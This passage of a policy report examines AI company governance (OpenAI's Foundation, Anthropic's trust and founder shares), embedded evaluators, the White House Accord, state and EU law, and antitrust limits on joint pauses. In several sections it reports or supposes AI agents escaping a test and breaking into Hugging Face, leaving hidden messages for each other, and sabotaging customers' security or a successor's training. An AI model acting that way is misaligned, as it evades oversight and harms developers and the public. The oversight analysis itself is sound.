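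Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed Delaware company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives Anthropic's expected value as $1.5 trillion. At that value, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, and plenty of investment funds could meet it. Shareholders who sued would still probably lose, because courts tend to uphold a decision that well-informed directors made without a personal stake in it.

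A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI registered as one in Nevada in 2023 and had quietly dropped the status by May 2024.

### What OpenAI's board could and couldn't do

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business. On paper, few boards have been freer than the nonprofit's to put a mission first. Its directors chose their own successors, had no duty to make money for investors, and could dismiss the chief executive.

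On November 17, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that employees revolted, investors applied huge pressure, and Altman was back four days later. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. After Altman returned, most of the directors who had removed him left.

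Neither the employees nor Microsoft had any legal right to overrule the board. But OpenAI was worth little without its researchers, so the board had to choose between taking Altman back and controlling a company with almost no staff. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a high price, which gave them a financial reason to want the old leadership back. The board weakened its position further by explaining very little about why it had fired Altman.

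A scholar who studies such arrangements told Fortune (2026) that the directors' attempt to make OpenAI safer seemed to have made it less safe, because Altman stayed while the directors and leading researchers who cared most about safety left. This may misread the directors' motive, since an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. The crisis therefore isn't a direct test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. A board that could show staff an alarming test result would probably keep more of them than one with a vague complaint about candour, but it would still need a successor whom they would follow.

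### The rights OpenAI's Foundation kept

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a large financial stake and the right to appoint and remove every director of the company. OpenAI confirmed this right in a memorandum with California's attorney general, who in return did not oppose the restructuring. Under the same memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and even halt the release of a model that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The terms also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions, which is a much clearer instruction than the usual duty to balance competing interests.

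State attorneys general supervise charities, so the attorney general of California or Delaware could go to court if the Foundation neglected its mission or OpenAI broke the agreement. This is probably the structure's greatest strength, because a public official can act for people who own no shares. But the official still has to find out about the problem and be willing to take on a very large company.

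The choice of directors is a weaker point. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be checking themselves. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but says "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap between the boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, observes the company's board without a vote.

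The scholar who spoke to Fortune argues that the directors are not really any more constrained than they were in 2023. This seems right about the power to appoint directors, which the same few people would have to use against each other. The power to halt a release is more promising because it gives the committee a less drastic option than dismissing the chief executive, and employees have less reason to revolt over a delay than over a dismissal.

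### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic began selling its shares to the public on November 19, 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which has no financial value but lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trust had less power at first. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a plan for it to elect one of five directors, then two, then three.

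The trust has seats for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although the founders helped select the first group. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four who held seats in October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). That could matter if the trustees had to decide whether to believe a technical warning that the chief executive was dismissing.

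*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. It would have to do so mainly through the directors it picks. The prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, but they get advance notice of certain major actions, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else is one such action under the company's charter, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

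The trust has been slow to use its power. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. The trust had a right to a board majority, but for those five months its directors held only three of the six filled seats, and the charter in force before the share offering let the chief executive break ties.

### The founders' 50.1%

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its shareholders in September 2026 to give the founders voting control over most corporate matters. The resulting structure has five kinds of shares.

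| Share | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of the general vote |
| Class F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose |
| Class T (one share) | The trust | Election and removal of four directors |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
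| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

The founders' 50.1% stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, after which the founders could decide every general shareholder vote while owning about 2% of the company. The prospectus states that buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

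The founders have to act as a group. If most of them can't agree, their share follows the public's votes. Their share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days, so two people could control it towards the end. After that, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. This makes a hostile takeover harder, but it could also make a failing board slower to replace.

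Who could remove the trust is less clear. Before the offering, Anthropic's charter let it turn the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. But the trust also has its own agreement, and loops complained in early October that it was still secret. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It also said that the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust agreement. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

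The trust is well protected from outside investors and from the founders acting alone, but less so from the founders and employees acting together, who are the people most likely to believe that Anthropic should stay ahead. Employees might side with the trustees, since many joined because they were worried about AI. But much of their wealth depends on Anthropic's share price, and OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023.

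Anthropic announced its six-week delay to pretraining 11 days after its shares began trading. Public shareholders had no vote that could have stopped the delay, so the company's structure did protect a decision that cost money. But the chief executive wanted the delay, so the episode doesn't show whether the trust or the board could have imposed one against his wishes.

### Companies that answer to a founder or parent

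Other frontier developers have no body like the trust or the Foundation. Google owns Google DeepMind, whose leaders spent years asking for more independence before Google ended the talks in 2021. If DeepMind's head wanted to halt a profitable model, executives at Google or its parent, Alphabet, could refuse. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that give them about half of the shareholder votes.

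Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling shareholder of Meta. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that he holds super-voting shares. If Meta's directors told him to withdraw a model, he could replace them. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI, which became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026. Shareholders of these companies can sue directors for disloyalty or gross carelessness, but an ordinary company has no duty to put safety above profit.

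Founder control can help when the founder is careful. Zuckerberg could halt a model faster than a committee could, even if every other shareholder objected. But nobody inside the company could make him halt it, so the public would be relying on his judgement alone. Founder control is common in the industry. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. The founders' share at Anthropic is therefore fairly ordinary, but the company's trust is unusual.

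### If the chief executive refuses to halt a model

Suppose a model earns its developer $1 billion a month, and new tests suggest that it has been secretly weakening customers' security. The board wants to withdraw the model, but the chief executive thinks the tests are wrong and refuses.

At OpenAI, the dispute could go through these steps.

1. The chief executive can say no at first. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group gives advice, but he or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.
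2. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule him. Its explicit power is to halt a release, so he might argue that it doesn't cover a model already on sale.
3. The company's board can dismiss him if he still refuses.
4. If the company's directors back down, the Foundation can replace them, though many of the same people would be voting.
5. An attorney general can ask a court to enforce the agreement. That might take weeks or months, and the model could keep running in the meantime.

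If all seven seats on Anthropic's board were filled and the trust's four directors agreed, they could order the halt and dismiss the chief executive. The founders couldn't remove those four in response, because normally only the trust can. But if one of the trust's seats was empty, the board could tie three to three. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive would then decide, unless he had a conflict of interest.

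If one of the trust's directors sides with the chief executive, the trust can replace that director, but 凤凰网 explains that its power over one of its four directors, the "designated" director, is limited. If the trust wants to appoint this director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to an employee vote. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister.

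The designated director's seat decides who has a majority, because without it the trust has only three reliable votes out of seven. If that director and the three whom the founders elect all support the chief executive, the model stays on sale unless the employees side with the trust. Anthropic has in effect given its staff a formal vote in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's staff settled by threatening to leave.

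Public shareholders could do very little at either company. They could sue, but the directors would say they had weighed the evidence and disagreed about it.

On paper, OpenAI's structure supports a halt better than Anthropic's, because a committee has the explicit power to order one and a public official can enforce it. Stokel-Walker quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly leaves such decisions to the board. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, though, because they have no financial interest in the company and don't sit on its board. A stronger design would let financially disinterested trustees halt a model themselves and let a public official enforce their order.

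Both companies would have the same practical problem, because the person who has to switch the model off works for the chief executive. A developer could prepare for this by naming an officer who must carry out a halt order and whom the chief executive can't dismiss. It could also promise employees that they won't lose their jobs or shares for obeying such an order.

### Checking whether a commitment is binding

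A director, funder or legislator can ask these questions about any limit that a developer says it has accepted.

- Where is it written? A company can usually rewrite a policy by itself. A charter needs a shareholder vote, and an agreement with an attorney general brings in someone from outside.
- Who would have to agree to remove it? If everyone on the list would gain from removing it, the commitment is revocable, however large the required majority.
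- Who can sue, and what could a court order? A right that only shareholders can enforce does little for the public.
- Does it require safety or only permit it? Public benefit status mostly lets directors choose safety. OpenAI's terms go further, because they rule out considering shareholders' returns on safety questions.
- Who chooses the people with the power to say no? They should have no shares in the company and no seat on the board they are meant to check.
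- Will they find out in time? They need test results before a release, and advice from experts who don't report to the chief executive.
- What happens if there is a vacancy, a tie or a deadlock? A majority on paper can disappear when one seat is empty.
- Would the staff carry out the order? If nobody has asked them, or named a successor to the chief executive, the board may have less power than its lawyers think.
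- Has anyone used the power against management's wishes, and did the decision last?
- Has the company published the full text? If the terms for changing a commitment are secret, outsiders should assume that it is revocable.

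## Putting leading developers under public oversight

The limits a developer builds into its own ownership can fail if its founders, directors and staff all want the same thing. Public oversight gives people outside the company part of the job of restraining the developer. Several arrangements described as oversight appeared in 2026. Some let outsiders do little more than read and comment, while a few laws let them fine a company or take its model off the market.

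### Five powers

An overseer can have up to five powers:

- to see, by reading internal documents, questioning staff and using unreleased models
- to test, by running experiments that the overseer chooses
- to publish what it finds
- to block a training run or a release
- to punish a company afterwards, for example with a fine

Each of these could have helped before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May 2026, an overseer with the power to see could have read the messages that OpenAI's agents were leaving each other. With the power to test, it could have run the same agents on a properly isolated network and watched how they tried to get out. A published warning might have alerted other companies. After the outage in early July, an overseer with the power to block could have stopped the tests from resuming until OpenAI understood what had happened. If OpenAI had expected a large fine for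 an escape, it might have spent more on preventing escapes.

The powers to inspect, publish and block are each much weaker alone. An evaluator who sees a problem but can't publish or block can only ask the company to fix it, and a regulator who can block but can't see problems has to guess when to block. It also matters who can take a power away, since a company can usually stop inviting an evaluator but can't stop a regulator from enforcing the law.

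### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often got access to a model only when it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier.

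In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports that the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

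These are good terms, but Anthropic had broader rights over the assessment that METR published three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed, as far as it could, the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers might have interpreted it differently if they had seen it.

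Anthropic's reason is plausible, and helping rivals speed up would be bad for safety. But the same reason could be used to justify withholding almost everything a leading company would like to keep secret. A regulator could partly solve this by letting a second team of evaluators, bound by the same confidentiality rules, read the full evidence and say whether they agree.

METR's access was still useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what METR read in the private version of the same report. Publicly, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called that more likely too high than too low, but also said a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied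 a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, so a law against lying about safety would probably not have covered it. Only someone who could read both versions could notice how much more certain the public one sounded.

### Who pays the evaluator

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, a month before announcing METR's access. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, and that Accenture uses Anthropic's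 coding tool, Claude Code, on a larger scale than any other customer.

Anthropic agrees that this isn't ideal. It would prefer the money to come from a government or a pool funded by several companies, but says neither exists yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the things an evaluator needs, including owning no shares in the company it evaluates and not depending on it. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but the managers who run the evaluations may worry about losing such a large contract. Accenture also has its own reasons for wanting customers to trust Claude.

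American national banks must pay fees for their own supervision, but they can't choose their examiners or withhold the fees when they dislike a report. Frontier AI developers could pay a similar levy, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing power, and a public body could use it to hire evaluators and assign them to companies.

### OpenAI's four pilots

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would start.

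| Organisation | What it will assess | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
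| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI from early December and can read private test results, OpenAI's arguments for why its models are safe, and some models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

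The restriction on internal-only models is the most worrying term. An internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and if Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it couldn't publish the result. However, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take its concerns to the committee directly. The public would have to trust the committee to act on the evidence.

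Apollo Research's rules on employees are also restrictive. Its staff can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also complained that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's Slack, where staff message each other. An outsider who could read different teams' conversations would have had a good chance of connecting the agents' messages in May with the July outage.

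Even when an employee tells Apollo Research something important, Apollo Research can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which also let Apollo Research say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable while someone fixes a security hole, but it needs a fixed end date so that it doesn't become a veto.

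OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose four good organisations and deserves some credit for running the pilots voluntarily, but he thinks the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but public officials shouldn't count its work as oversight.

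Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits it worked under as essential. This right burdens OpenAI little today, but it makes narrow access embarrassing, and legislators can use the published list of refusals when they write a standard for all developers.

### Whether oversight works without penalties

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf objects that banks listen to those supervisors only because of government penalties, and expects AI evaluators to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

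Karpf's argument that either high or low pay could compromise evaluators may be even harder to answer. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If Anthropic pays evaluators that much, they have a reason to please it. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help, but a cooling-off period also makes the lower-paid evaluator job less attractive.

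In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes a similar case against METR in particular. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants, who can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

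Karpf and Gyges are right that METR can't block or punish anything. But it can publish, in some ways more than a bank supervisor, who usually has to keep examination results secret. METR corrected earlier accounts of the size of the Hugging Face attack, and NPR reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace led to calls for new regulation. Like the work of a reporter with very good sources, what METR publishes could sometimes lead to changes in the law.

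Penalties aren't enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Its supervisors could see the problems and had the legal power to punish the bank, but they hadn't made the bank fix them in time.

The companies accept part of the criticism. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators immediately and called on governments to require them at every frontier developer. Anthropic says evaluators make its responsibility for safety easier to verify and don't reduce it. Transluce says its work can't replace other forms of oversight. If so, the current pilots are best treated as practice for a legal requirement. A regulator could learn from them which records matter and which redactions companies need, but shouldn't delay the law until every pilot is finished.

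### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. The two-page document describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

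1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

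The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Large banks have similar layers of oversight, but they also have a supervisor who can give them orders. The Accord has no such supervisor and creates no new legal requirements, and the external auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Trump called the agreement morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms in much the same way.

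The Accord covers unreleased models, because its controls apply during training. Meta and xAI, whose founders have almost complete control over them, also promised an outside audit under the Accord. But the promise is so general that a company can meet it by doing very little. OpenAI presents its pilots as meeting its commitments under the Accord, although they offer less than Altman promised 17 days before OpenAI's president signed it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering turning the Accord into law. If it does, the definition of "independent" will probably matter more than the number of layers.

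### The laws already in force

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which give it some information the public doesn't have. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't let California test a model or stop its release, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation.

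A company with a model earning $1 billion a month would earn back a $1 million fine in about 45 minutes. Large developers will therefore care more about bad publicity than about a single fine. A court case could also force them to hand over documents.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company earning $1 billion a month, the maximum would be $360 million, or 11 days of revenue.

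On paper, the European Commission is the strongest overseer of America's leading developers. But the EU's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a developer could largely avoid it by keeping its best model for internal research or selling it everywhere except Europe. The Commission would also find it difficult to withdraw a popular American product if the US government threatened to retaliate. European law is therefore a useful backup, but a poor substitute for oversight by the country where the companies train their models.

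The arrangements give outsiders very different powers.

| | See | Test | Publish | Block | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what risk staff see | Yes, with internal tools | Yes, after redactions | No | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | What OpenAI approves | Yes, on agreed models | Only on released models, after redactions | No, but it can alert a committee that can | No |
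| White House Accord | An outside auditor checks controls | The same auditor | Reports go to the board | No outsider can | No |
| California | Incident reports and risk summaries | No | Companies must publish their plans | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| European Union | Documents on demand | Yes | Limited by trade secrecy | Yes, on the European market | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue |

### What Congress might add

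In a September essay, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Frontier companies would first accept embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI improves, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check compliance.

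In November, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever more capable successors without human help), and pacing the frontier. The first three would mostly give outsiders the powers to see, test and publish. The speed limit and pacing would need someone who could order a company to stop.

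Regulators would also need an accurate way to measure a developer's pace. METR estimated Anthropic's pace at 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the legal limit were twice the historical rate, a company could plausibly argue that it was well within the limit while its regulator believed it was far above. Limits on things that are easier to measure, such as the computing power used for research or the waiting time before a new model can help build the next one, would be easier to enforce, though companies would look for ways around them.

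Karpf suspects that Amodei supports only regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage. A law requiring what Anthropic already does would indeed cost its rivals more, and slowing everyone equally would preserve Anthropic's position. That doesn't make the rules bad, but it is a reason to have someone else write the details and to check whether a smaller competitor could comply with each rule.

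In October, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had drafted a confidential bill and had been circulating it in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Without licences, a company could hire whichever evaluator was easiest on it, unless another rule prevented this. Imminence is also hard to prove when the evidence is as ambiguous as METR found it at Anthropic, so a regulator might have strong reasons for concern months before it could show a judge that disaster was close.

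The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said this wording was imprecise and that it would rewrite it. In his November essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, and states should be free to go further in most areas. He also says companies that obey the law should still be liable when their carelessness harms someone. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law replace state rules only on the specific matters it already covers. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarises a contrasting White House proposal, not yet enacted in July, to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. This would remove California's powers without giving them to anyone else.

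Liability lets injured people punish a company, and no president or company can take that power away. But courts usually act after the harm, and a company that caused a catastrophe might not have enough money to pay for it. Karpf cites a suggestion from Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could already be much more aggressive. For example, it can act against companies that deceive their customers, which could include companies that break a public promise about safety.

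### When oversight gives the president too much power

A government that can block any model can also use that power against its opponents. A president could delay a model because the company's chief executive had criticised the administration, or approve it only if the company dropped its restrictions on surveillance. The leading developer's AI would then strengthen the executive branch, and the public would have even less protection than the company alone had provided.

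The US administration used its leverage in a similar way in its dispute with Anthropic over military use. It labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the government. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. So the courts checked the administration slowly and incompletely, even though Anthropic could afford excellent lawyers.

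The government's private reviews of unreleased models and its request for a pause in cryptography research are harder to judge. These may all have been good decisions. But a company has reasons to agree to an official's private request even if the law doesn't require it, because the government buys its products, controls its exports and can investigate it. Outsiders can't tell whether the official was worried about safety, whether other companies got the same treatment, or what the company received in return.

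Weak formal oversight may make this worse. The Accord has no legal test for whether a company has kept its commitments, so a president who calls the Accord morally binding can decide for himself who has broken it. A clear law would give the government more power to stop a dangerous model while making it harder to punish a company it dislikes.

### Checks on the power to block

Congress could start by listing the reasons for which an agency may block a model, such as a specific danger to human life or evidence that the developer can't control it. Refusing a military contract or criticising the president would not be on the list. Every order to block a model should be in writing, name the official responsible and have an end date. The public should learn that the order exists, even if the reasons for it have to stay secret.

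Courts need to be able to review these orders quickly. An agency could impose a hold of, say, 30 days on its own authority, but would need a judge's approval to extend it. This is safer than Anthropic's draft, under which the model would apparently stay available until the government won in court. The judge could examine secret evidence in private, but should also hear from the company. America's foreign intelligence surveillance court usually hears only the government's side, and has approved the great majority of its requests. Even a single 30-day hold would take away a third of a developer's three-month lead, so an agency shouldn't be able to impose repeated holds on the same grounds.

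Legislators of both parties should receive every order, including the classified parts, within a few days. They would also need advisers who could understand the evidence. Congress funded its own Office of Technology Assessment until 1995 and could set up something similar for AI.

Dividing the power among several agencies also helps, but the details matter. Suppose each of two agencies has an 80% chance of recognising a truly dangerous model and a 10% chance of giving in to political pressure to block a safe one. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the agencies decide independently.

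| Rule | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of a political block |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides alone | 80% | 10% |
| Either agency can block | 96% | 19% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 1% |

The second rule is best against dangerous models, and the third is best against abuse. Congress could get much of the benefit of both by letting either agency impose a short hold but requiring both to agree before asking a court for a longer one. But if the same president can dismiss the heads of both agencies, both may give in to the president, and the risk of a political block could be close to 10% again. At least one of the people who must agree should therefore be someone the president can't dismiss, such as a federal judge.

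The agency that tests models shouldn't also buy them. The Department of War wants capable models with few restrictions, and the NSA may want to keep a code-breaking ability for itself. Both have expertise a regulator needs, and they should be able to give evidence. But neither should decide alone which models the public may use.

### Signs of weak oversight

The most common sign that oversight isn't independent is that the company chooses its overseer. The company can reasonably approve individual evaluators for security reasons, but it shouldn't also pick the organisation, set its questions, pay it and decide whether to rehire it. Someone assessing an arrangement should ask what would happen after a damaging report. If the company could hire a different evaluator the next year, the current one has a reason to soften its findings.

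Another warning sign is that reports stay private. Some secrecy is necessary, especially about unfixed weaknesses, but an evaluator should still be able to publish its main conclusions, the access it requested and didn't get, and how much redactions affected what it could show. If a company won't allow even this, outsiders should give the evaluation very little weight, whatever the evaluator's reputation.

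The most serious sign is that nobody else can block a decision. A legislator can test this by asking a developer who, apart from its own executives, could stop a training run tomorrow, and what law would make the company obey. For a model that an American developer trains and uses only inside the company, the answer today may be nobody. If the answer is the president, the legislator should then ask who could overrule him.

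## Letting developers cooperate on safety without forming a cartel

Even if no regulator can order AI developers to slow down, the leading developers could agree to do so together, so that none falls behind the others. But competitors who agree to produce less or sell later are acting like a cartel, and antitrust law severely punishes that. In 2026, AI companies therefore asked for an antitrust exemption, which would let them make agreements that the law might otherwise forbid.

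### Why a joint slowdown looks illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", so the companies lose once someone proves they made the agreement, whatever their reasons. Price-fixing is the best-known example. Agreeing to limit output is another, because a shortage also raises prices.

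Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause fits this description because the companies would promise each other to stop developing and releasing products. The US government has previously objected to agreements to slow innovation. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to hold back devices that reduced air pollution, and the carmakers settled.

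Developers can't rely on safety as a defence in an antitrust case. An engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and courts couldn't make an exception for an industry that thought competition was dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the companies. But developers also have to consider the years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the agreement.

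### Three agreements

If several developers told each other about threats, such as the accounts that someone used to attack a model or the way an AI agent escaped from a test, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and find this lawful. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress put this into law the next year. The same reasoning should apply to most technical warnings about AI. The sharing would become legally doubtful if the companies also discussed prices or future products, or agreed not to serve a particular customer.

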